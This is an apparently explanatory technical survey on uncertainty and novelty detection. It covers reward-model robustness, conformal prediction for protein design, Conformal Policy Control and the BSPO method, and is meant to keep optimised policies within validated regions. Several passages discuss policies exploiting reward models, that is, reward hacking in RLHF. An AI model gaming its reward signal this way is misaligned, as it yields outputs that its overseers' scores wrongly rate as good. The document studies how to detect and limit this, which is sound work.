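They had crowd workers rate the quality of 100 summaries from each of four datasets on a scale of 1 to 5, then compared the ratings with each score using Kendall's $\tau$. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a $\tau$ of 0.3 means the rankings put 65% of pairs in the same order. In the table, a positive value means that lower perplexity or novelty goes with higher-rated summaries.

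| Score | BBC | CNN and Daily Mail | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Input novelty | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Output novelty | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity and output novelty | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |

Perplexity predicts quality fairly well on BBC articles but becomes less useful as the text gets less familiar. Input novelty has almost no relation to quality within each of the first three datasets, yet the correlation is 0.336 when all four are pooled. This is largely because quality differs between datasets, with average ratings ranging from about 3.5 for BBC summaries to 1.9 for summaries of chats. A score that only identifies the dataset can therefore appear to predict quality, but it would be much less useful for choosing between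 two summaries of similar articles.

The combined score in the last row adds the percentile ranks for perplexity and novelty. A summary at the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for novelty scores 110, so the system withholds it before one at the 50th and 40th percentiles, which scores 90. Ren and colleagues suggest that the combination works because perplexity reflects ambiguity in the text, while novelty reflects a lack of training data. In translation, combining perplexity with input novelty gave a $\tau$ of 0.361, slightly above the 0.336 of COMET, a separate network trained on human judgements of translations. Novelty alone beat perplexity only when the system withheld more than about 65% of its translations.

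*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) later made selective generation one of the standard tests for language models. According to *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025), distance-based scores fell well short of trivial baselines on selective generation. It is also hard to choose reference data for these scores with large language models, because their pretraining data is huge and usually secret, and a model may perform poorly on some of the tasks that data contains.

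Vazhentsev and colleagues change both the distance and the reference. They compute a Mahalanobis distance for every token at every layer, average over the tokens, and train a linear regression to predict quality from the layer averages. The reference contains only tokens from responses that passed a correctness check. In experiments with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets, they report substantial improvements over existing methods. Someone has to label responses as correct or incorrect, but the reference is then a sample of responses of known quality, which brings it close to the validated distribution.

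### Unfamiliar outputs and wrong outputs

A detector can be good at finding novelty and still make a system's output worse. *RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) measured this by removing the translations that each detector flagged and checking the quality of the rest. The paper's own detector, also called RAINPROOF, uses only the model's next-token probabilities. One version measures how far these probabilities are from uniform, and another compares them with those from a reference set of familiar inputs.

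The tests covered two kinds of novelty. In a language shift, the model receives text in a related language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish. In a domain shift, it receives the right language but a different kind of text, such as medical or parliamentary documents. Each threshold was set to discard about 20% of familiar inputs. The table gives the average BLEU score of the remaining translations. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

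| Detector | Domain shift, novel inputs | Domain shift, all inputs | Language shift, novel inputs | Language shift, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 46.2 | 18.3 | 50.1 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 33.4 | 42.1 | 20.0 | 50.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 43.1 | 45.4 | 20.6 | 55.3 |
| RAINPROOF, no reference | 46.2 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 61.6 |
| RAINPROOF, with reference | 37.4 | 46.3 | 24.7 | 55.6 |

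Filtering works well for language shifts because the models fail badly on them. One Spanish model returned a Catalan sentence untranslated. Filtering works less well for documents from another domain, which the models translated almost as well as familiar text (43.3 against 46.9). RAINPROOF with a reference had the highest average AUROC on domain shifts, 0.86, and removed 63% of the novel inputs. But the translations of novel inputs it kept were 5.9 points worse than the unfiltered set, so it had mostly discarded the better ones.

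Conversely, a version of COMET that estimates quality without a human translation detected language shifts with an AUROC of only 0.71 and domain shifts with an AUROC of 0.73. Darrin and colleagues conclude that novelty detection and quality estimation are related but different problems. For a reward model, the corresponding mistake would be to penalize an unusual response that the model had scored correctly.

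### A reward model with translated and scrambled text

In their 2023 paper *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project on a dataset in which people had compared pairs of summaries. They machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and kept the original human preferences as the correct answers.

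They measured calibration as well as accuracy. The reward model's confidence in a comparison is the Bradley–Terry probability that the response with the higher score wins. If 100 comparisons each have a confidence of 0.8 and the model gets 65 right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 15 percentage points. The expected calibration error sorts comparisons into ten groups by confidence and averages the groups' gaps, weighted by group size. The table also gives the AUROC of a detector they built from the model's scores.

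| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | – |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 0.631 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0.728 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 0.771 |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, nearly a third of the model's advantage over guessing, while translating the prompts lowered it by only two points. LeVine and colleagues did not test why, but part of the reason may be that both responses share a prompt. If a strange prompt raises or lowers both scores equally, the ranking stays the same. The model may also make little use of the prompt. Even when they replaced prompts with random words, accuracy fell less than they had expected. A reward model can apparently learn a lot about which summary people prefer without comparing either one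 with the original text.

In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, with increasing probability. On slightly scrambled responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. On heavily scrambled ones, confidence dropped too, and the calibration error became smaller than on the original text. Low confidence therefore identifies gibberish but not responses that are only a little unusual, where a warning would be more useful. They caution that scrambling doesn't represent any real-world shift and that the human preferences may no longer apply to heavily scrambled text.

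Later work shows that the damage depends on the type of shift and of reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares explicit reward models, which output a score through an added layer, with implicit ones, which derive it from a language model's token probabilities. On familiar maths data, both were about 97% accurate. When the tokens in the responses changed, the explicit model was 98.8% accurate and the implicit one 51.5%. When the subject changed, implicit models did as well as explicit ones or better. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) finds that process reward models, which estimate from a partial solution whether the final answer will be correct, were more overconfident when a weaker model had written the solution or the problems were harder.

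### A classifier's detector with only one score

LeVine and colleagues wanted a detector that needs only the reward model's scores, since developers often keep its training data and internal vectors private. They adapted the energy score from image classification by treating the two responses in a comparison as if they were classes:

$$S = -\log\big(e^{R(x, y_1)} + e^{R(x, y_2)}\big)$$

A higher $S$ means greater novelty. The AUROCs in the table are modest, and a threshold that accepted 95% of the original pairs also accepted about 71% of the pairs with translated responses.

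The adaptation changes what the score measures. A classifier's logit for ramen tends to rise as a picture looks more like the ramen in its training data, so low logits across all classes suggest an unfamiliar picture. A reward model's output rises with the estimated quality of the response. For example, if the two responses in an English pair receive rewards of 1 and 0, those in a translated pair −1 and −2, and those in a pair that exploits the reward model 6 and 5, then $S$ is about −1.3, 0.7 and −6.3. The detector ranks the translated pair as the most novel and the exploiting pair as the most familiar, even though the reward model assigns a 73% probability to the first response being better in all three pairs.

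For a single response, the formula reduces to $S = -R(x,y)$, so flagging a high $S$ means flagging a low reward, and subtracting $S$ from the reward only doubles the reward. The detector can flag translated responses if the reward model gives them low scores, but it can't flag responses whose scores are too high, which are the ones policy training favours.

Another problem is that $S$ depends on the arbitrary zero point of the reward scale. Adding 3 to both scores for a prompt lowers $S$ by 3, even though the model's preference and confidence stay the same.

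### Chosen shifts and trained shifts

In all of these tests, researchers chose the novel text without trying to raise a reward model's score. A high AUROC shows that a detector recognizes the kind of change they chose. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, widen the range of novel text by having a language model write examples for training the detector. They report far fewer false alarms than earlier methods, including on a task from reward-model training. But people still decide what kind of novelty the language model should imitate, whereas policy training produces novel text without anyone specifying the kind.

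A detector may do well on a test because of something simpler than novelty, such as text length. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested a detector on ordinary text messages and spam, and its AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.530 when he matched the two groups by length. If a policy learns to write longer responses, a detector like this could raise an alarm about the length alone, and it could miss a harmful change that doesn't affect length.

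Distance can also rank novel text backwards. In a test on hate speech, a classifier trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.644 from nine internal features, while distance from ordinary text, computed from the same features, reached only 0.444. Saghir explains this by splitting a group's average squared distance from the reference into two parts:

$$\text{mean squared distance} = \text{squared distance of the group's centre} + \text{spread around that centre}$$

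Suppose familiar texts lie along a line with mean 0 and variance 1, and novel texts have mean 0.5 and variance 0.25. The average squared distance from 0 is 1 for the familiar texts but 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for the novel ones. The novel texts have a different mean, yet they are closer to the familiar mean on average because they vary less. Saghir found this reversal on some datasets but not others.

The same thing could happen to a policy that settles on a narrow style. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes policies whose responses lay closer to the reward model's training data while an ensemble of reward models became less certain about them. It links this pattern to low diversity among the responses. Miao and colleagues, by contrast, measured larger distances for reward-hacked responses in a reward model with a specially trained internal representation. Dai and colleagues found that reward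 models lose accuracy on some of the unfamiliar responses that RLHF generates, but tests on fixed text cannot show which pattern a particular training run will produce.

A direct test has to use the policy's own outputs during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tests the reward itself this way, on problems with an answer key. It compares the reward with the true correctness of all 25,600 answers the policy wrote over 100 training steps, and the average reward stays 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout. This check is easy with an answer key, but for open-ended responses someone would have to keep collecting human judgements as the policy changed.

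## Protein design, where the model chooses its own test points

Protein engineers also use a model's scores to choose new proteins, and must decide whether to trust those scores. They have an advantage over people who train chatbots because a laboratory can measure the property being scored, such as how brightly a protein glows.

*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who has measured the fitness of some proteins, where fitness is any property she wants more of, such as fluorescence. She fits a regression model that predicts fitness from a protein's sequence, then looks for a new sequence with a higher predicted fitness than any she has measured. The simplest strategy, which *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering* describes as widely used, is to test the sequences with the highest predictions.

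This search picks out proteins whose fitness the model overestimates, as well as good proteins. Suppose 1,000 untested sequences all have a true fitness of 1.0, and the predictions scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 0.2. The expected error is zero for a sequence picked at random, but about +0.65 for the sequence with the highest prediction, which is the one the engineer would choose to make.

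### Feedback covariate shift

Fannjiang and colleagues call this situation feedback covariate shift and define it in three steps.

1. The engineer draws training inputs $X_1, \dots, X_n$ independently from a distribution $P_X$ and measures their labels $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$. The rule linking inputs to labels is the conditional distribution $P_{Y \mid X}$.
2. The training data determine a new input distribution, usually through a model fitted to them.
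3. The test input comes from this new distribution, and its label follows the same rule $P_{Y \mid X}$ as before.

In ordinary covariate shift, the input distribution also changes while the rule stays fixed, but the test data are independent of the training data. For example, a hospital may use a prediction model built from another hospital's records. Its patients differ from the other hospital's, but they would have been the same whatever the other hospital recorded. In protein design, a single faulty measurement in the training data can change the model and therefore the proteins it proposes.

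The rule stays fixed because a protein's fitness doesn't depend on why someone made it. The corresponding assumption for a language model is that people's opinion of a given answer doesn't change when the policy produces it more often.

### Conformal prediction

Fannjiang and colleagues want a range of plausible fitness values for each designed protein, with a guarantee on how often the range contains the true value. They start from conformal prediction, a method that builds such ranges around the predictions of any model.

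The simplest version sets some measured proteins aside for calibration. Suppose nine proteins were held out of training, and the model's absolute errors on them are 0.02, 0.05, 0.07, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.30. A tenth protein comes from the same distribution, and the model predicts a fitness of 1.1. Its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so there is a 90% chance that it isn't the largest. The interval 1.1 ± 0.30, or 0.8 to 1.4, therefore has at least a 90% chance of containing the true fitness.

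This argument holds even if the model is inaccurate, because a bad model has large calibration errors and so gets wide intervals. But the ten proteins must be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. A protein that an engineer chose for its high prediction is not exchangeable with proteins drawn at random, because its error is more likely to be among the largest.

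If $C(X)$ is the interval for input $X$ and $\delta$ the permitted rate of misses, the guarantee is

$$P\big(Y_{\text{test}} \in C(X_{\text{test}})\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The probability is an average over all training and test data, so it can hide large differences between groups. *Beyond Heuristics*, which applies conformal prediction to chemicals, warns that intervals can contain the true value too often for drug-like compounds and too rarely for environmental contaminants even when the overall rate looks correct.

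### Restoring the guarantee with likelihood ratios

When the input distribution changes, calibration proteins that resemble the new ones should count for more. In 2019, Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to do this for ordinary covariate shift, by weighting each protein by its likelihood ratio:

$$v(x) = \frac{\tilde p(x)}{p(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of the sequence under the training distribution, and $\tilde p(x)$ is its probability under the new one.

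Suppose the engineer has 99 calibration proteins. Ninety lack a certain mutation and have errors of 0.2, while the other nine have the mutation and errors of 0.5. Without weights, an interval of plus or minus 0.2 is just wide enough for 90% coverage. Suppose also that the design procedure puts the mutation in half of its proteins, compared with one in eleven in the training distribution. The likelihood ratio is then 5.5 for proteins with the mutation and 0.55 for those without it. If the new protein has the mutation, the 90 proteins without it carry 47% of the total weight, the nine with it another 47%, and the new protein 5%. The interval must therefore widen to plus or minus 0.5.

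The weights can also show when there is too little data. If one training protein in 100 has the mutation and every designed protein has it, the ratio is 100 for proteins with the mutation and zero for the rest. If only one calibration protein has the mutation, that protein gets half the weight and the new protein gets the other half. With only 50% of the weight on calibration data, no finite interval can guarantee 90% coverage. An infinite interval works like a novelty flag, but it is based on a stated error rate instead of a distance threshold.

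Feedback covariate shift needs different weights, because the new distribution itself depends on the training data. Fannjiang and colleagues consider all $n+1$ proteins together, without knowing which one is the designed protein. They calculate how probable it is that protein $i$ was designed and the others were training data:

$$w_i \propto \frac{\tilde p_{D_{-i}}(x_i)}{p(x_i)}$$

$D_{-i}$ is the set of all the other proteins with their labels, and $\tilde p_{D_{-i}}$ is the distribution the design procedure would have produced from that set. The label probabilities cancel because the same rule $P_{Y \mid X}$ generates the labels for training and designed proteins.

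These weights take a lot of computation. The designed protein has no label yet, so the engineer has to try many candidate values and refit the model for each one. With 96 training proteins and about 110 candidate values, that would require more than 10,000 models. For ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, each prediction is a linear function of the candidate value, so 97 models are enough. An engineer with plenty of data can avoid the repeated refitting by setting some proteins aside for calibration. Once the model is fixed, the designed proteins are independent of the calibration proteins, and the ordinary weights are correct.

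### Two protein experiments

To check the intervals, Fannjiang and colleagues needed the true fitness of every protein a model might propose. They used data on two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. An earlier study had measured the brightness of all $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ combinations at a red and a blue wavelength.

In each trial, they fitted a ridge regression to 96, 192 or 384 randomly drawn sequences. They then drew a designed protein from the distribution

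$$\tilde p(x) \propto e^{\lambda \mu(x)}$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the predicted fitness and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the design favours high predictions. At $\lambda = 0$, all sequences are equally likely. At $\lambda = 6$, a sequence is about 20 times as likely as one whose prediction is 0.5 lower. (The policy that maximises RLHF's KL-penalised objective has the same exponential form, multiplied by the reference model's probabilities.)

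The experiments used 2,000 trials per setting and a target coverage of 90%. For blue fluorescence, most sequences at $\lambda = 0$ had a fitness below 0.5, while many designed at $\lambda = 4$ or above reached about 1.5. Coverage stayed close to the target, with a maximum of 92.4% at $\lambda = 6$ with 96 training sequences. But the intervals widened as $\lambda$ rose. In the most aggressive settings with little training data, many contained the entire range of fitness values in the dataset, so an engineer could not use them to narrow down a design's fitness even though they satisfied the guarantee.

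Fannjiang and colleagues also tried the weights for ordinary covariate shift, which ignore the feedback and have no coverage guarantee in this setting. The resulting intervals tended to be wider than necessary, especially with little training data and a high $\lambda$. They still reached the intended coverage in this experiment, but they might not elsewhere.

The intervals also showed a difference between the two colours that was not visible in the predictions. For red fluorescence, the average prediction kept rising with $\lambda$, so the predictions alone gave no reason to stop increasing it. But above $\lambda = 2$, the whole interval was less often above the fitness of a natural parent protein. For blue fluorescence, larger values of $\lambda$ continued to help up to 6, the highest value tested.

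The second experiment used about 8.5 million variants of the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy. A variant's fitness was its ability to package genetic material. Fannjiang and colleagues held out one million variants, trained a neural network on the rest, and calibrated on 10,000 of the held-out variants in each of 500 trials. Coverage was very close to 90% at every $\lambda$ from 1 to 7. Almost no intervals were infinite up to $\lambda = 4$, but more than 17% were at $\lambda = 7$. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest a $\lambda$ of 4 or 5 as a reasonable compromise.

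Overlap also limited the test. Only held-out variants had measurements, so Fannjiang and colleagues had to select the designed proteins from them. This gave several thousand proteins per trial at $\lambda = 1$ but sometimes fewer than ten at $\lambda = 7$.

### Estimating a new policy's risk from a safe policy's data

Fannjiang and colleagues recommend using their intervals to choose $\lambda$. But an engineer who compares intervals at several values of $\lambda$ and then chooses one has used the calibration data to select the design distribution. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that the coverage guarantee holds only for a design procedure chosen in advance, without using the intervals. Their method makes the choice part of the calibration.

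They start with a safe policy whose failure rate is known to be acceptable and an untested, optimized policy that may perform better. A failure can be any outcome the user wants to limit, such as a protein that cells can't produce. A policy's risk is its expected failure rate.

Suppose there are only two actions. Action A fails 1% of the time and action B fails 20% of the time. The safe policy picks A 90% of the time and B 10%, so its risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. The optimized policy picks A 20% of the time and B 80%, so its risk is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 20% = 16.2%.

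An engineer who doesn't know the two failure rates can still calculate the second risk without running the optimized policy. Suppose 1,000 records of the safe policy contain 900 uses of A with nine failures and 100 uses of B with 20 failures. The likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, for A and 0.8/0.1 = 8 for B. The weighted number of failures is 9 × 0.22 + 20 × 8 = 162, and dividing by 1,000 gives 16.2%. In general,

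$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{opt}}}\big[\ell(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{safe}}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{safe}}(y \mid x)}\,\ell(x,y)\right]$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The recorded failures supply what the ratio alone lacks, which is how often each action goes wrong.

If the safe policy never picks B, its records contain no information about B's failure rate. The optimized policy's risk could then be anything from 0.2% to 80.2%, and more records from the safe policy would not narrow the range.

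### Why the boldest policy that looks safe is a biased choice

An engineer might estimate the risk of many candidate policies in this way and pick the most aggressive one whose estimate is below the limit. Even if each estimate is right on average, this procedure favours policies whose estimates happen to be too low.

Suppose the limit is 5%, ten candidate policies all have a true risk of 6%, and each risk estimate has a 30% chance of falling below the limit. If the estimates were independent, at least one unsafe policy would pass 97% of the time. Estimates from the same records are correlated, so the real chance would be lower, but the bias remains. Prinster and colleagues connect this bias to the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the highest estimated value tends to be one whose value was overestimated.

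### How Conformal Policy Control works

Conformal Policy Control considers a series of policies between the safe one and the optimized one. It puts a cap $c$ on the ratio of the optimized policy's probabilities to the safe policy's, then rescales the result to add up to one:

$$\pi_c(y \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x),\; c\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

This cap applies to each action separately, whereas a KL penalty limits the average logarithm of the ratio. The table shows the cap applied to the two-action example.

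| Cap $c$ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 90% | 10% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 7.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 10.5% |
| 8 | 20% | 80% | 16.2% |

At $c = 0.5$, for example, the smaller values are 0.2 for A and 0.05 for B, which become 80% and 20% after rescaling.

The method chooses the cap in four steps.

1. Run the safe policy and record which actions fail.
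2. Start with a cap so low that the capped policy is the same as the safe one.
3. Raise the cap gradually and estimate the risk at each value from the weighted records. Include one imaginary future action that fails and has the largest weight any action could have.
4. Stop when the estimate exceeds the user's limit, and use the last cap that passed.

Suppose the limit is 5%. At $c = 0.5$, the weights are 0.89 for A and 2 for B. With the 1,000 records above, the estimate is (8 + 40 + 2)/1,002, or 4.99%, so the cap passes. With only 100 records, containing one failure of A and two of B, the imaginary failure matters more. The estimate is 6.8%, so the method has to choose a lower cap.

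Starting from the safe end also prevents the method from picking an aggressive policy because of one lucky estimate, since every lower cap must have passed too. This precaution reduces the selection bias but doesn't remove it completely. For a limit $\delta$ below one half and losses between 0 and 1, Prinster and colleagues prove that

$$\text{risk} \le \delta + (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ bounds how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms and on average, when a different record is left out of the calibration. If $\delta$ is 5% and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the bound is 6.9%.

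The theorem assumes exact weights, which require a sum over every possible order of the records. Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights by treating all past policies as a single mixture, and estimate the largest weight from samples. The proof therefore doesn't strictly cover the version they tested.

To sample from the capped policy, they use rejection sampling, which draws an action from a policy that is easy to run and accepts it with a calculated probability. At $c = 0.5$ in the example, the system can draw from the safe policy, always accept B, and accept A 44% of the time. The accepted actions are then 80% A and 20% B. About half of all draws are rejected, but neither policy needs retraining, and a user can change the limit later.

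### Tests on medical answers, data selection and sequences

Prinster and colleagues report three main experiments. The first tests a related method from the same paper that adjusts a filter on a model's answers instead of the policy that generates them. GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered nearly 5,000 medical questions, and GPT-4o had split the answers into separate claims. The filter removes claims whose confidence score is below a threshold, to limit the share of false claims among those it keeps.

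A stricter threshold can increase the share of kept claims that are false. Suppose that, of three claims, the one with the highest confidence score is false and the other two are true. Keeping all three makes one third of the kept claims false, while keeping only the highest-scoring one makes 100% of them false. The original version of conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to other kinds of loss, assumes that a stricter setting never increases the loss. The new version doesn't need this assumption. Over 25 random splits of the data, it kept the average share of false claims at or below every target from 0.5% to 10%. It also kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, and often many more. GPT-3.5-Turbo had also labeled the claims as true or false by comparing them with reference answers, so the guarantee applies to those labels.

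The second experiment applies Conformal Policy Control to active learning, in which a model chooses the data points whose labels it will learn from. The three datasets covered a robot arm, aircraft wing noise and medical service use. The optimized policy favoured points the model was uncertain about. Prinster and colleagues marked some points, mostly unusual ones, as infeasible, so the optimized policy tended to choose infeasible points. The controlled policy started with 48 points and added ten more. It kept the rate of infeasible choices at the 20% limit while its prediction error fell, in some cases below the uncontrolled policy's.

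The third experiment is the closest to RLHF. A language model with 14 million parameters wrote 32-token sequences, and an artificial test function scored them. The function imitates protein design by making some sequences infeasible and scoring the others higher if they contain certain patterns. The safe policy came from supervised fine-tuning, and the optimized policies came from repeated training on preference pairs. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences soon rose above 80%. Conformal Policy Control held that share near the chosen limit while scores continued to improve.

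Limits above 60% gave slightly better final scores than no control, probably because the policy wasted fewer attempts on infeasible sequences. This supports the claim that some caution can help optimization, but a policy that fails more than half the time would be unacceptable where failures are dangerous.

Prinster and colleagues also compared their method with a standard optimizer at three levels of randomness, with a limit of 40%. The standard optimizer exceeded the limit at all three levels, while the controlled version stayed well below it. An engineer using the standard optimizer would have had to search for a suitable setting by trial and error, causing failures along the way.

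### What the designer knows and what can still go wrong

The designer knows the new output distribution, which is the main advantage over the classifier setting. *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings* had to estimate the likelihood ratio from unlabelled patient data from the original and new hospitals. A protein engineer who samples from a formula can calculate this ratio, and so can someone training a language model. If the system also selects among its samples, for example by keeping only the one with the highest score, the calculation has to include that step.

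A protein engineer may also want to make an unfamiliar protein because measuring it would improve the model. *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering* describes search methods that choose sequences unlike the training data for this reason. Likelihood ratios let the engineer estimate the risk of making such proteins, provided that the safe policy sometimes produces similar sequences.

A tiny overlap is not enough in practice. If the safe policy picks B once in 1,000 actions, 1,000 records might contain a single use of B. That record gets a weight of 800, so the estimated risk of the optimized policy is either 0.2% or 80.2%, depending on whether that one action failed. The true risk is still 16.2%. If the safe policy never picks B, neither does the capped policy, whatever the cap. The method then avoids an unknown danger but provides no way to learn whether B is any good.

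The failure rates of A and B and the mix of situations in which the policy acts must also stay the same between calibration and use. Prinster and colleagues say that a chatbot may need fresh calibration data if users begin to ask it about new subjects. The guarantee is also an average over situations, so it does not establish that a particular answer is safe.

Someone must also be able to recognise a failure. Laboratories can measure packaging, and a fixed rule determines which artificial sequences are feasible. For open-ended answers, people would have to judge a sample of the safe policy's responses. Those judged responses would be the validated distribution, and the weights would extend the conclusions to the new policy only to the extent that the two policies' responses overlap.

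Overlap is much harder to get with long text, because the likelihood ratio of a response is the product of the ratios of its tokens. If training makes each token 5% more probable, the ratio is about 4.8 for 32 tokens, the length in the sequence experiment, and about 17,000 for 200 tokens. With 1,000 calibration records of average weight 1, a single imaginary failure with a weight of 17,000 would push the estimated risk to about 95%. The method would then have to lower the cap until the policy was close to the safe one again, even if the longer responses were harmless.

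## Human preference data as the reference

Prinster and colleagues estimate a new policy's risk from records of an older policy's failures. The closest equivalent in RLHF is the preference dataset, which contains judgements of real responses. The reward model was also trained on this dataset, so the dataset is an obvious reference for deciding whether a response is novel to the reward model.

### What a preference dataset covers

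A preference dataset contains responses that particular models generated for particular prompts, and the policy in training is often not one of those models. Developers can fit a reward model to a public dataset once and then use that reward model on several policies.

Two groups whose experiments appear below worked from public datasets. Dai and colleagues used UltraFeedback and trained a policy called Alpaca-7B. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used HelpSteer2-Preference and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In their simulated experiments, both groups kept the existing responses but had a gold reward model relabel the pairs.

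A policy can therefore be outside the reference before its training begins. Suppose the responses in the dataset are short paragraphs, and the new policy starts out answering in bulleted lists. A detector might flag 95% of its responses at step zero. If the share later reaches 98%, the developer learns very little about what training changed. Measuring the flagged share on the untrained policy first would at least separate the initial mismatch from later drift.

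A reward model's scores can still be useful despite a mismatch at the start. The reward model that LeVine and colleagues tested lost only 6.6 percentage points of accuracy when they translated the responses. The loss of accuracy on a new policy's responses has to be measured for each pairing of reward model and policy.

Prompts can also fall outside the dataset. Dai and colleagues point out that the reward model may be unable to reliably score any response to an unfamiliar prompt. A detector would then flag every candidate, so it couldn't help the trainer choose among them.

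### Which tokens the data support

Even 30,000 preference pairs contain only 60,000 responses, and a new policy will rarely repeat one of them word for word. A useful reference therefore needs a rule for deciding which other responses count as familiar. Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), a method from Dai and colleagues, applies its rule one token at a time.

Dai and colleagues treat writing as a series of decisions. The state $s$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action $a$ is the next token. Let $b(a \mid s)$ be the probability that token $a$ follows $s$ in the preference data. They call this distribution the behavior policy, a term from offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from recorded decisions without making new ones.

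A token is supported if $b(a \mid s) > 0$, and a response is supported if all its tokens are. Their reason for requiring every token to be supported is that a language model writes each token based on the earlier ones, so the reward model's errors accumulate after one unfamiliar token.

To estimate $b$, they change the reward model slightly. A standard reward model no longer has the language model's next-token layer. Dai and colleagues keep that layer next to the scoring layer and train both together:

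$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)\big] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log b(a_t \mid s_t)\big]$$

Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and the second trains the model to predict the text of the preference dataset. With $\alpha$ set to 0.01, the combined model predicted preferences about as well as a standard reward model at all three sizes tested. It also needs little extra memory or computation, because one network predicts both preferences and text.

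### Giving unsupported tokens the lowest value

BSPO changes the estimated value of individual tokens. A trainer could instead subtract a penalty from the score of any response with an unsupported token, but that would lower the score of the whole response.

In reinforcement learning, $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward that a policy can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then continues as usual. The Bellman operator improves an estimate of $Q$ by replacing each value with the immediate reward plus the estimated value of what comes next:

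$$\mathcal{T}^{\pi}Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

The new state $s'$ is $s$ with $a$ added at the end, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. BSPO uses this operator for supported tokens only:

$$\mathcal{T}_b^{\pi}Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} \mathcal{T}^{\pi}Q(s,a) & \text{if } b(a \mid s) > 0 \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

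$Q_{\min} = r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward from receiving the lowest possible reward at every step forever, so no token can have a lower value.

Suppose a policy has written half a sentence and can continue with one of two tokens. The supported token leads to a final score of 2. The unsupported token leads to a score of 6, which the reward model gives by mistake. Ordinary training moves the policy towards the unsupported token. If $Q_{\min}$ is −15, BSPO gives the unsupported token a value of −15, and training moves the policy away from it.

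The change also affects earlier tokens. If the policy still picks the unsupported token 20% of the time, the value of the half-sentence is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−15) = −1.4, ignoring $\gamma$, while under ordinary training its value would be 2.8. Once the policy stops picking the unsupported token, the value rises to 2, the same as under ordinary training for a policy that always picks the supported token.

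Dai and colleagues prove four results about this operator.

1. Applying the operator to any two estimates of $Q$ shrinks the largest difference between them by at least a factor of $\gamma$. Repeated use therefore leads to a single answer, whatever the starting estimate.
2. In that answer, every unsupported token has the value $Q_{\min}$, and every supported token has a value between $Q_{\min}$ and its ordinary one.
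3. A policy that always picks the token with the highest value uses only supported tokens. For such a policy, the values of supported tokens are exactly the ordinary ones.
4. Repeating the two steps (estimate the values, then pick the best tokens) improves the policy every time until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

Dai and colleagues summarise their method as penalising unfamiliar values without affecting familiar ones. As the half-sentence shows, this is exactly true only after the policy has stopped using unsupported tokens.

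More importantly, "best" in the fourth result means best according to the reward model. The policy stays within the region that the preference data support, but the proof doesn't show that the reward model is right there. If the reward model overrates some supported response, the best supported policy will produce it.

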